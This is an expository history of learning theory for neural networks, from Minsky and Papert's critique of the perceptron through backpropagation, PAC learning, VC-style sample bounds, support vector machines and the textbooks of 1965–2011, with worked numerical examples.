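Minsky and Papert also attacked the convergence theorem directly. They called it "vacuous" to cite the theorem as assurance that a machine will learn, because trying every setting of a real machine's weights would also eventually find a solution if there were one, as would Rosenblatt's random corrections. They argued that what matters is how much faster the machine learns than it would by exhaustive or random search.

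Parity shows how slow the perceptron rule can be. Suppose a picture has 20 points and the machine has every possible mask, including an empty one that is always on. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) masks, and the same number of possible pictures. With all these masks, parity is linearly separable, so the theorem applies.

With two points instead of 20, let c be the weight of the empty mask, a and b the weights for the single points, and m the weight for both. The sums for the four pictures are c, c + a, c + b and c + a + b + m. The weights start at zero and change by whole numbers, so when training ends the first and last sums must be at most −1 and the other two at least 1. Adding the first and last sums and subtracting the other two leaves m, so m is at most −4. In the same way, the weight of a mask on j points must be at least 2ʲ in size, which is 1,048,576 for the mask on all 20 points.

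The mask that covers all 20 points is on only for the completely black picture. Each correction on that picture changes the mask's weight by 1, so the rule must get the picture wrong at least 1,048,576 times, whereas a machine that memorized answers would need to see it once. The squares of the smallest possible weights add up to 5²⁰, and the black picture switches on all 2²⁰ masks. The theorem's limit, R²/γ², is therefore exactly 10²⁰ corrections, which would take about three million years at a million per second.

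Storing the weights is also wasteful, because they need more than ten bits each on average, while the answer for each picture needs only one. Minsky and Papert say in the book's introduction that such cases are probably typical, but parity is an extreme one. The "vacuous" charge is fair against the bare statement that the rule eventually stops, but not against the mistake bound, which guarantees fast learning if the margin is large. A designer could hope to get a large margin by choosing units to suit the task, and Minsky and Papert agreed that perceptrons with well-matched units could learn usefully.

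These theorems do not rule out networks with trainable hidden layers, which can compute parity with one hidden unit per point and no large weights. The first unit switches on if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output weights alternate between +1 and −1. Such networks were known as Gamba machines, after the physicist Augusto Gamba. Minsky and Papert noted in 1967 that these machines handle parity neatly, but thought that connectedness would still take an exponential number of units. In the book they gave only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to many layers was "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

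Block defended Rosenblatt's side in a 1970 review. He argued that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two tangled figures on the book's cover is connected, so a model of human perception need not do better. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as a finished structure when its supporters saw it as "a temporary handhold". His reply has some force as a defence of the perceptron as a brain model, but he offered no method for training the more complex machines.

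### Why research slowed

In the popular story, *Perceptrons* brought neural network research to a halt. Lehigh University's library exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* says the book made the field temporarily unpopular. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* put more of the blame on readers who drew false conclusions from the theorems, such as that no neural network can compute exclusive-or, and estimate that over a decade of progress was lost. Minsky and Papert replied in the 1988 edition that progress had already virtually halted before the book appeared, because the field lacked adequate theory.

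The dates support them for two of the three main groups. Widrow's group gave up on neural networks around 1965 or 1966. Widrow told Olazaran that the reason, if anything, was their failure to train multilayer networks. The group was meanwhile successfully using the Widrow–Hoff rule in antennas that learned to ignore interference, and the rule later became standard in modems. Widrow considered the theorems in *Perceptrons* "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated machines his group had worked on.

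The SRI group stopped at about the same time, when its Army funding ran out. Rosen recalled that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time", and Nilsson thought they had gone about as far as they could. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language LISP, and built a mobile robot, Shakey, that relied on symbolic reasoning. Widrow and Nilsson were recalling decisions from more than twenty years earlier, but Nilsson's 1965 book confirms that the SRI group knew about the training problem at the time.

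But Minsky had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had been a consultant at SRI, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed agreed that his arguments had influenced the field well before the book came out in 1969. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and wrote that part of the motive was that money and effort were going to misguided applications of neural networks. The book came out too late to have affected these two cases, but Minsky and Papert may still have had an influence.

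Rosenblatt continued to work on a perceptron called Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971. He had trouble funding his research. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants "well before" Minsky and Papert's book. Denicoff's office typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which could spend millions, preferred symbolic artificial intelligence.

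After Rosenblatt's death, his Cornell colleague Richard O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. O'Brien blamed the loss of funding on the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the 1970 military budget that limited the Pentagon to research with direct military relevance. The two men disagreed about how well funded Rosenblatt had been, but neither blamed the book.

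Olazaran calls the book the "last push" in a controversy that was already going against neural networks. He argues that readers wrongly applied its theorems about single-layer networks to all neural networks, and that the rise of symbolic artificial intelligence, with its computers and funding, made this reading hard to resist. Papert conceded that the field had taken the book as proof that neural networks were bad in general. The book probably discouraged newcomers in the 1970s more than it drove out existing researchers, but this is hard to measure because people who never entered the field left few records.

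Olazaran also holds, as a principle of his sociological method, that technical superiority is the outcome of a controversy and cannot be its cause. His own interviews fit this poorly, because Widrow and the SRI researchers described a specific technical failure and left for work that was going better.

Minsky and Papert's explanation, a lack of theory, is close to what these researchers reported, but the researchers lacked a training method that worked, with or without a proof. In 1969 Minsky and Papert had allowed that "some powerful convergence theorem" might be found for multilayer machines, but backpropagation revived the field in the 1980s without one.

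## Backpropagation and the search for guarantees, 1986–2011

Widrow's group and the SRI group had struggled to train hidden units because the examples give the right answer only for the output. Backpropagation solves this by computing how a slight change in each weight would affect the output error. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented the method and showed that hidden units trained this way can learn useful features. They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently discovered variants of it.

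### How backpropagation works

The method needs units whose output changes smoothly. A small change to the weights of an on-off unit usually has no effect on its output, so it gives no hint about which way to go. Rumelhart and colleagues instead used units with the output

y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The output rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. Its slope is y(1 − y). The error on one example is E = ½(y − d)², where y is the network's output and d is the target.

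Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, with no thresholds. Both inputs are 1 and the target is 0, as in exclusive-or. Hidden unit A has input weights of 1 and −1, and hidden unit B has input weights of −1 and 1. The weights from A and B to the output unit are 2 and −2, respectively.

The forward pass computes the output. The weighted sums of A and B are both 0, so each outputs 0.5. The output unit's sum is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so it also outputs 0.5, and the error is 0.125. The backward pass then starts from the output and computes the slope of the error, which is how fast the error rises as each quantity increases:

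| Quantity | Calculation | Slope of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| Output unit's sum | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Each weight into the output unit | 0.125 × 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Output of A | 0.125 × 2 | 0.25 |
| Output of B | 0.125 × (−2) | −0.25 |
| Sum of A | 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Sum of B | −0.25 × 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Each weight into A | 0.0625 × 1 | 0.0625 |
| Each weight into B | −0.0625 × 1 | −0.0625 |

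Researchers in the 1960s lacked slopes like those for the outputs of A and B. These slopes show that A's output should fall and B's should rise, although the example gives no target for either. If a hidden unit feeds several other units, the slope for its output is the sum of the contributions from all of them, and the same calculation works backwards through any number of layers.

Gradient descent then subtracts a small multiple of each slope from the corresponding weight. If we subtract the slopes themselves, the output on this example falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass. We could also find them by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network, but a network with 10,000 weights would need 10,000 extra runs.

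### Why the convergence proof does not carry over

If two weight vectors both separate the examples, so does their average, because the average of two positive sums is positive. The perceptron's solutions therefore form a single region, and each correction makes progress toward it. In networks with hidden units, the average of two solutions is not always a solution.

Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned exclusive-or. Swapping all the weights of one hidden unit with those of the other gives a different set of weights that produces the same outputs. Halfway between these two solutions, both hidden units have the same weights and act as a single unit. The network's output then depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs and never reverses direction as that sum increases, so its boundary is a line. No line can separate the two classes in exclusive-or, so the error is low at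 both solutions and higher halfway between them.

An error surface with this shape is not convex. On a convex surface, such as a bowl, the error halfway between two points is never higher than the average of their errors, and any point where descent stops is a lowest point. On other surfaces, descent can stop above the lowest point. For example, if the two hidden units start with identical weights, backpropagation gives them identical corrections, so they stay identical and the network never learns exclusive-or. Rumelhart and colleagues started with small random weights to avoid this.

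Even with random starting weights, training can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues called this risk the method's "most obvious drawback", but they found that networks very rarely got stuck in a local minimum much worse than the best solution. This had happened only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections created paths around the poor minima.

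Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, tested backpropagation on tasks where they knew the best possible result. They generated examples with a network that had ten hidden units and random weights, so another network of the same size could in principle reach zero error, but none of the networks they trained did. With 2,000 training examples, networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on both the training examples and new ones. Lawrence and colleagues thought the larger networks did better because they were easier to train, and would have expected extra units to do harm if the ten-unit networks had reached zero error.

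### What the first networks learned

In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to recognize whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. A perceptron connected directly to the inputs cannot do this, because no single input is evidence for or against symmetry. Their network, which had two hidden units, learned the task after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns.

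In each hidden unit, inputs at mirror-image positions had equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern gave a sum of zero. The three weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4. Each of the eight possible half-patterns therefore gave a different sum, which only its mirror image could cancel. The two hidden units had the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetrical pattern switched one of them on, and that unit switched off the output. The training set contained every possible pattern, so this experiment tested optimization but not generalization.

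Another experiment did test generalization, though only slightly. Rumelhart and colleagues drew two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relative or relatives. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it answered the other four correctly. Some hidden units had come to represent nationality, generation or branch of the family, although the input identified each person only by a separate unit. People in matching positions in the two trees had similar representations, so facts about one family helped the network with the other.

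This network had about 630 weights, more than six for every training fact, so it was already overparameterized. The four test questions were too few to show how much that mattered. Rumelhart and colleagues also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, mainly to make the weights easier to interpret, though later theory gave another reason to do so.

### PAC learning

In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had proposed a definition of learning that limits computing time as well as error. It became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Suppose an unknown classifier from some family labels the examples, and the learner has to find a classifier that nearly always agrees with it. The family is PAC learnable if some algorithm can do the following for every classifier in the family and every source of examples:

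- With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a classifier whose risk is at most ε, for any positive δ and ε that the user chooses.
- The number of examples and the computing time grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Growth like n³ is acceptable, but growth like 2ⁿ is not.

If the family is finite, a short argument limits the number of examples. A classifier with risk above ε gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If there are H classifiers in the family, the chance that any bad one gets all m examples right is below He^(−εm). This falls to δ when

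m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A network with 1,000 weights, each taking one of 256 values, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. For a risk of at most 10%, with 99% certainty, the formula requires about 55,500 examples. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of settings, the requirement is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the maximum risk, ε.

Linear classifiers also satisfy the separate limit on computing time. The perceptron rule is not enough to prove this, because it can be extremely slow when margins are tiny. Linear programming, another method for solving linear inequalities, finds a separating boundary in polynomial time whenever one exists.

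In the talk *Predictive models from interpolation*, Hsu (2019) pointed out that the standard PAC setting, which assumes noise-free labels and a family of functions with limited capacity, is "far from what is happening in practice".

### Three units are enough to make training hard

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, showed that training even a very small network can be computationally hard. Their network has any number of inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and each unit is either on or off. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights makes the network classify a given list of examples correctly. Because this problem is NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for it could be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

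The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a training set. In the puzzle, we have a list of groups of people and must split the people into two teams so that no group is entirely on one team. Each person gets one input. The training set contains:

- one positive example with every input at 0
- a negative example for each person, with only that person's input at 1
- a positive example for each group, with its members' inputs at 1

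Suppose the output unit answers +1 only when both hidden units are on. Both must then be on when every input is 0, and each person's own example must switch at least one of them off. We assign each person to a team according to which hidden unit their example switches off. If a whole group were on the same team, their negative weights would add up and the group's example would switch off that unit too, so the network would get it wrong. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a solution to the puzzle, and any solution to the puzzle gives weights that fit the examples. Further examples force the output unit to behave as assumed.

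If there are three people and every pair of them is a group, the puzzle has no solution, because two of the three must be on the same team. So no network of this kind can fit the corresponding seven examples. With hundreds of people and groups, it can be very hard to tell whether a solution exists.

But this result concerns the hardest training sets, and there is no reason to expect images of digits to encode a difficult puzzle. The number of inputs also matters. With two inputs, a line can label 1,000 points in at most 999,002 ways, by Cover's count, so a computer could try every combination for the two hidden units, about a trillion. With hundreds of inputs, there are too many combinations to try. A designer can also add hidden units or accept a few errors, which the problem as stated doesn't allow. Blum and Rivest concluded that choosing a suitable network and a suitable encoding of the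 inputs was important. They left open whether their result holds for smooth units like those used in backpropagation.

### Ten examples per weight

Another question was how many examples a network needs once training has succeeded. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, answered it for networks of on-off units by extending the counting argument of Cover, Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The first unit in a network can label m examples in only a limited number of ways. Each of these determines what the next unit receives, and that unit can also respond in only a limited number of ways. Multiplying these numbers for all N units gives at most

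(Nem/W)ᵂ

labellings by the whole network, where W is the number of weights, including thresholds, and e is about 2.718. For a fixed network, this grows only polynomially with m. It also implies that the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(eN), so it's not much larger than the number of weights.

From this count, Baum and Haussler proved that a network will almost certainly have a risk of at most ε if it gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the training examples right and the number of examples is at least

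(32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

They also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed. For networks with one hidden layer, any learning method that uses fewer than a constant times W/ε examples will do badly on some sources of examples. On those sources, it has at least a 1% chance of choosing weights with a risk above ε, even though weights with no errors exist.

Baum and Haussler thought that the constant 32 was certainly too high and that the logarithm might be unnecessary. Without the constant and the logarithm, the requirement is W/ε, or ten examples per weight for an error of 10%. Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb from experience, and Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well in practice. It also fits Cover's result for linear classifiers, where about one new point in nine is ambiguous at ten examples per weight.

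We can test the rule on a network for reading handwritten digits, built at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used digits from zip codes on US mail that passed through Buffalo, where Rosenblatt had built the Mark I. The training set had 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, and the test set had 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits.

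The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because many connections shared weights. In the first hidden layer, for example, 576 units detected the same feature in different places. Each received input from a 5-by-5-pixel square, and all 576 used the same 25 weights and the same threshold. Rosenblatt had wanted a machine that could recognize the same feature in different positions, and weight sharing provided this ability directly.

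After 30 passes, which took about three days including testing, the network got 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the test digits wrong. The comparison with Baum and Haussler's figures is as follows:

| | Number of training examples |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb for 10% error | 25,780 |
| Rule of thumb for 3.4% error | About 76,000 |
| Baum and Haussler's formula for 10% error | About 11.6 million |
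| Actual training set, with 3.4% error | 9,840 |

The formula strictly applies only to two-class networks of on-off units with separate weights, so its figure is a rough guide. The rule of thumb was also far too pessimistic here. An earlier network by the same group had 9,760 free parameters and trained on 7,291 digits, fewer than one per parameter, yet its error on handwritten test digits was about 5%.

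This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a number of examples that is enough for any source and a lower limit that applies only to the worst sources. Handwritten digits are evidently much easier than the worst case. But someone who took the rule as a minimum would have rejected two networks that worked.

Le Cun and colleagues nevertheless followed the general advice to keep the number of free parameters small. They wrote that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many to generalize well. Their results support this only weakly. All the test errors were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on those was about 4.6%. The earlier network, which had four times as many parameters, did only slightly worse, at 5%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the newer network had also trained on printed digits.

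### Breiman's questions and Bartlett's partial answer

In a 1995 essay about refereeing papers for NIPS, the main neural network conference, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why networks with a great many parameters do not overfit, how many parameters they effectively have, why backpropagation doesn't end up in a poor local minimum, and when to stop training. He had left academic probability to become a consultant, and he later complained that statisticians' focus on models of how data arise had led to "irrelevant theory" (Breiman, 2001). The title of a commentary published more than two decades after the essay, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, repeats his question about overfitting almost word for word.

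Not everyone agreed that large networks worked well. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had concluded in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992) that the feedforward networks of the time were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in machine perception and learning. But Lawrence and colleagues found a clear example of what puzzled Breiman. They trained networks to recognize ten people from five photographs each. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or 364 for every training image. The largest had the lowest error on both the training images and another 50 images. Training all the networks for twice as long made little difference. The test set was small, but a rule based on counting weights would have predicted the opposite result.

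Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...*, offered a partial explanation in 1996: how large the weights are can matter more than how many there are. VC bounds look only at whether each answer is right or wrong. A network trained with backpropagation has a numerical output, and training usually pushes it well away from the boundary between the classes. Bartlett counted a training example as clearly correct only if the output was on the right side of zero and at least γ away from it. The risk is then, with high probability, at most

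(fraction of training examples not clearly correct) + (a term for the complexity of the networks)

The second term shrinks as the number of examples grows. It depends on the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts only labellings in which every output falls on the correct side of a chosen level by at least an amount proportional to γ. A network with small weights cannot produce large differences in output between similar inputs, so it can achieve few such labellings.

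Bartlett measured the size of the weights by A, the largest sum of the absolute weights going into any one unit. A unit that averages a million inputs has a million weights of one millionth each, so the sum is 1. For networks with bounded inputs, the bound depends heavily on A and on the number of layers, but for a given A it does not depend on the number of hidden units. For a fixed γ, doubling A multiplies the required number of examples by about 64 in a two-layer network and by about 4,096 in a three-layer one.

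This result supported weight decay and early stopping, which practitioners already used. Weight decay, which Rumelhart and colleagues had used in the family-tree experiment, shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Early stopping ends training before the weights have grown large.

Bartlett's bound was still too loose to predict the error of a real network. Even if the fat-shattering dimension is 1, the bound's second term is about 26 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 95% certainty. Bartlett showed that a large network need not overfit if its weights are small and nearly all its answers are clearly correct, but not that backpropagation would find such weights, so Breiman's question about local minima remained open.

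### Support vector machines

For linear classifiers, theory led more directly to a practical method. In the 1974 leave-one-out argument, the bound on the perceptron's error depends on R²/γ² and not on the number of inputs. This suggests looking for the boundary with the largest margin, even if there are very many inputs. The support vector machine does exactly that. It finds the smallest weights that satisfy

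y(w · x − b) ≥ 1

for every example, where b is the threshold. The nearest example is then at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so making the weights as small as possible makes the margin as large as possible.

For the six points on graph paper, the solution is w = (2/3, 2/3) and b = 7/3. The boundary is the line where the coordinates add up to 3.5, which has the largest possible margin. Three of the points, (1, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3), lie exactly at the margin and are called the support vectors. Deleting the other three points would not change the line.

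This problem is convex. If two sets of weights satisfy all the inequalities, so does their average, and the squared length of the weight vector is a bowl-shaped function. The problem therefore has no false minima, and standard methods can reliably find the best solution. Unlike the perceptron's result, this solution does not depend on the starting weights or the order of the examples.

In 1992, Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik combined this idea with the kernels that Aizerman and colleagues had used for the perceptron. This made curved boundaries with large margins practical. Boser had also worked on the digit network. In 1995, Corinna Cortes and Vapnik published a version for data that no boundary separates. It allows some examples to violate the inequality but penalizes them according to the hinge loss.

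Vapnik's general principle for choosing a classifier, which Hsu quotes in the 2019 talk, is to minimize the sum of the training error and the theorem's bound on the gap between training error and risk. The support vector machine loosely follows this principle by keeping both the violations and the weights small. But the bounds were too imprecise to settle every choice, so users usually picked the kernel and the size of the penalty by testing on held-out data.

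### The voted perceptron

The theory of margins also renewed interest in the perceptron. In 1999, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the voted perceptron, which trains in the usual way but keeps every weight vector it has used. To classify a new example, it takes a vote in which each weight vector counts in proportion to the number of training examples it classified correctly before its next mistake. Suppose one weight vector classifies 1,000 examples correctly, and then a mislabelled example changes it just before training ends. The ordinary perceptron would use the damaged weights, but in the voted perceptron the earlier weights would easily outvote them.

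Freund and Schapire tested the method on handwritten digits. With kernels, it was much more accurate than a perceptron with flat boundaries. It was slightly less accurate than support vector machines, but faster to train and much easier to program. Voting helped most when training was short. After many passes, the voted and ordinary versions performed about equally well.

They also proved a mistake bound for a single pass over data that are not separable. Choose any direction u of length 1 and any margin γ. For each example, let dᵢ be the amount by which it falls short of that margin, or zero if it doesn't, and let D be the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. The perceptron then makes at most

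(R + D)² / γ²

mistakes. If every example meets the margin, D is zero and we get the original bound back.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh extend the proof, which makes non-separable data separable by giving each example an extra input of its own, with a value of Δ for that example and 0 for all the others. The perceptron receives a nonzero value from each extra input only once, so these inputs never affect its predictions. But they allow the separating vector u to have an additional weight for each example, just large enough to make up that example's shortfall. This makes the examples separable, so the ordinary bound applies. Choosing the Δ that minimizes this bound gives the formula.

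Suppose R is 1 and γ is 0.1, and four examples out of a million each fall short by 0.2. D is then 0.4, so the limit on mistakes rises from 100 to 196. On a second pass, every example would need another extra input, so D would grow. The bound therefore does not imply that the corrections ever stop, and for exclusive-or they continue forever.

As with separable data, online-to-batch conversion turns this mistake bound into a guarantee about new data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe a procedure from 2004 that selects one of the weight vectors used during training. With high probability, the selected vector's risk is at most the fraction of mistakes made during the pass plus a correction that depends only on the number of examples and the required certainty. For 60,000 examples and 95% certainty, the correction is about nine percentage points. This is far better than the bounds for networks of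 the time, but several times larger than the error rates people measured on handwritten digits.

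## What students were taught before deep learning, 1965–2011

Between 1965 and 2011, textbooks taught the perceptron convergence theorem, generalization bounds and the training of multilayer networks, but few covered all three in any depth. The subject was split among several fields. Engineers taught pattern recognition, artificial intelligence researchers taught learning as a branch of logic, and theoretical computer scientists taught PAC learning. Psychologists and physicists wrote some of the first textbooks on neural networks.

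### The pattern recognition textbooks

The first general textbook on pattern recognition was Nilsson's 137-page *Learning Machines* (1965). Nilsson proved the convergence theorem and explained Cover's count of separable labellings, which a reader can use to calculate how likely a perfect fit would be if the labels were random. The book has no bound on the error on new data; Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced theirs three years later.

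Nilsson had less to say about layered machines. A year earlier, in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements* (1964), he had asked the US Air Force to fund work on a theory of such machines. In another proposal, undated and put online by SRI (2021), the institute's researchers expected the most "concrete analytical results" from linear machines, for which they already had a convergence proof.

A linear machine is a linear classifier for any number of classes. It has one weight vector for each class and picks the class with the largest weighted sum. If the right class is A but the sum for class B is at least as large, the training rule adds the instance x to A's weights and subtracts it from B's. Carl Kesler saw that this is the ordinary perceptron rule applied to a single long weight vector, made by joining the class vectors end to end. Each correction adds one long example to it, with x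 in A's place, −x in B's place and zeros elsewhere. The convergence theorem therefore applies, with R² doubled because x appears twice.

Five more textbooks appeared in 1972 and 1973. Cover (1973) reviewed all five and gave the highest praise to *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*, by Richard Duda and Peter Hart of SRI. Duda and Hart described eight ways of finding a linear boundary, including the perceptron rule, relaxation and linear programming. They proved that the perceptron rule converges, and they told readers which of the book's arguments were not rigorous.

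Students also learned that a classifier can use too many measurements. One example was a result by G. F. Hughes about dividing all possible inputs into m cells and choosing each cell's label from the training examples in it. For a fixed number of examples, the average error falls at first as m grows, then rises towards 50%. Ten yes-or-no measurements, for instance, make 1,024 cells. With 100 training examples, at least 924 cells are empty, and the classifier can only guess the labels of inputs that fall in them.

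This is much the same advice as that drawn from the bias–variance tradeoff. It is sound for a classifier that treats every cell separately, but linear classifiers and networks can apply what they learn in one cell to others, so the result has little bearing on them.

William Meisel's textbook was less careful. Meisel imagined a designer who has 100 examples of each of two classes and can separate them perfectly with a line using two measurements. The designer then adds 98 measurements of pure noise to each example. Meisel claimed that any boundary that separates the examples in the new 100-dimensional space must also separate them on the original two measurements. Cover pointed out that this is false. By his count, 200 points with 100 measurements each are separable more than half the time even if coin tosses decide the labels, so a perfect boundary may rely mostly on the noise.

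Engineers continued to teach this material for decades. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection of reprinted papers, includes Rosenblatt's 1960 report on perceptron simulations. The 2001 second edition of Duda and Hart's textbook, written with David Stork, still devotes much of its chapter *Linear Discriminant Functions* to how training procedures converge.

### Machine learning starts again from logic

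AI researchers had meanwhile turned to symbolic methods. Hardt and Recht write that work on statistical learning continued in the 1970s in Soviet journals and in those of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. In *On Machine Learning*, the opening editorial of the journal *Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) recalled that research on learning had gone with pattern recognition when that field and AI separated.

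AI researchers who wanted to return to the study of learning held their first workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. Hardt and Recht date it to 1981, but Langley and Tom Mitchell, one of the organizers, both give 1980. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, plays a recording of Tom Dietterich, who attended as a student and remembers about 30 people giving 30 completely different talks. They believed that a learning problem had a right answer, usually a particular logical expression. They considered any other expression wrong, even if it fitted the training data equally well. Dietterich says they had no established idea of a separate test set.

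This field had its own convergence proof. For his doctoral thesis, Mitchell had developed version spaces, a method that keeps track of every rule consistent with the examples so far. Suppose objects are red or blue and square or round, and a rule can specify a colour, a shape, both or neither. That makes nine rules. If a red square belongs to the class, four rules remain: "anything", "red", "square" and "red square". If a blue square does not belong, only "red" and "red square" remain. If a round red object belongs, only "red" is left, and the program can detect that learning is complete.

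Unlike the perceptron rule, version spaces can show when only one answer fits the examples. But this guarantee holds only if every label is correct and the true rule is among the candidates. A single red square with the wrong label would eliminate the last remaining rule.

Langley wrote in 1986 that machine learning shared AI's bias towards symbols over numbers and was much closer to AI and cognitive science than to pattern recognition. He welcomed theory but called the field largely an empirical science, and he expected most papers to describe a running program that improved over time. He also listed two meanings of the word "generalization", and neither was success on new examples.

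Researchers from these fields sometimes taught together. In spring 1986, Mitchell taught a course with Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who published on backpropagation that year. The course covered architectures for intelligent agents.

### The theory course

By 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis had published a theory of how many examples a learner needs, which assumed that training and test examples come from the same random source. Mitchell recalls that researchers in the early 1980s had no theory of how many examples were needed, and he credits Valiant's 1984 definition of PAC learning with both ideas. His account suggests that AI researchers knew little of the Soviet work. Anselm Blumer and three colleagues brought the VC dimension into PAC learning in 1986.

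PAC learning developed in theoretical computer science, where the main concern was computing time. Valiant told Mitchell that one result in particular had persuaded people of PAC learning's value. The result concerns logical formulas made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". With ten variables there are 960 possible clauses. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every clause that a positive example makes false. The first positive example removes 120. By the formula for finite families, about 6,700 examples are enough for a risk of at most 10%, with 99% certainty.

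Yet it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a given formula of this kind true. Learning can be easier because the learner only has to do well on inputs likely to turn up. The answer surprised Mitchell, who thought Valiant's main contribution was a way of stating the learning problem that made theory possible.

Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani wrote a textbook for courses on this theory, *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (1994). They proved bounds based on the VC dimension and showed that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient method can learn every small logical circuit. They applied the bounds to neural networks in a short section but did not explain how to train one. In *Conceptual Foundations of Statistical Learning* (2021), Shalizi still recommended their book for a theory course and sent students who wanted a broad range of algorithms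 to other courses.

In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995), Vapnik presented the Soviet work to a wide English-speaking readership. He stated the perceptron's mistake bound and the main VC bounds, but left most of the proofs for a longer book. For practical use, he mainly recommended the support vector machine. He described backpropagation briefly and warned about local minima, slow convergence and settings that could not be derived from theory, but acknowledged that networks often worked well.

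### Learning to train a network

Students who wanted to train networks used other books, such as the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by a research group led by David Rumelhart and James McClelland. In one chapter, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams derived backpropagation and applied it to exclusive-or, parity and other tasks. They recommended adding part of the previous weight change to each new one, a technique called momentum, which allows larger steps without making the weights swing back and forth.

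They had no guarantee that training would succeed, but they thought their experimental results were enough to answer Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines.

In 1988 McClelland and Rumelhart followed the volumes with a handbook that included software and exercises. Readers could train a network on exclusive-or on a personal computer and see how the result depended on the starting weights and the step size.

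Some books on networks did include proofs. *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation* (1991), by the physicists Hertz, Krogh and Palmer, proves that the perceptron rule converges. Christopher Bishop proved it too in *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995), which also explains backpropagation in detail and briefly covers the VC dimension. Bishop relied more on weight decay, early stopping and held-out data than on the VC bounds to control a network's complexity.

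### Theory and networks in the same course

By the mid-1990s, machine learning had become much broader. According to Langley's *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* (1997), most researchers in the field in 1986 accepted only a few methods, mainly ones that learned logical rules or decision trees. Ten years later, they also published work on neural networks and probabilistic methods. General textbooks followed, usually with neural networks in one chapter and learning theory in another.

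Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997) shows how little the two chapters had to do with each other. In the chapter on networks, Mitchell stated the perceptron convergence theorem, referred readers elsewhere for a proof and gave full instructions for backpropagation. His main example was a network that classified photographs of faces by which of four directions the person was facing. It had 960 inputs, three hidden units and four outputs, for a total of 2,899 weights, including thresholds. After training on 260 photographs, it classified 90% of a separate test set correctly.

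In the theory chapter, Mitchell gave a formula, based on the VC dimension, for a number of training examples that is enough for any source. For a single linear classifier with 960 inputs, an error rate of 10% and 95% certainty, the formula gives about 540,000 examples. The network was more complex than a single linear classifier and reached the same error rate with 260 examples. Like Baum and Haussler's formula, Mitchell's covers the worst case, so a student could not have used it to plan the experiment.

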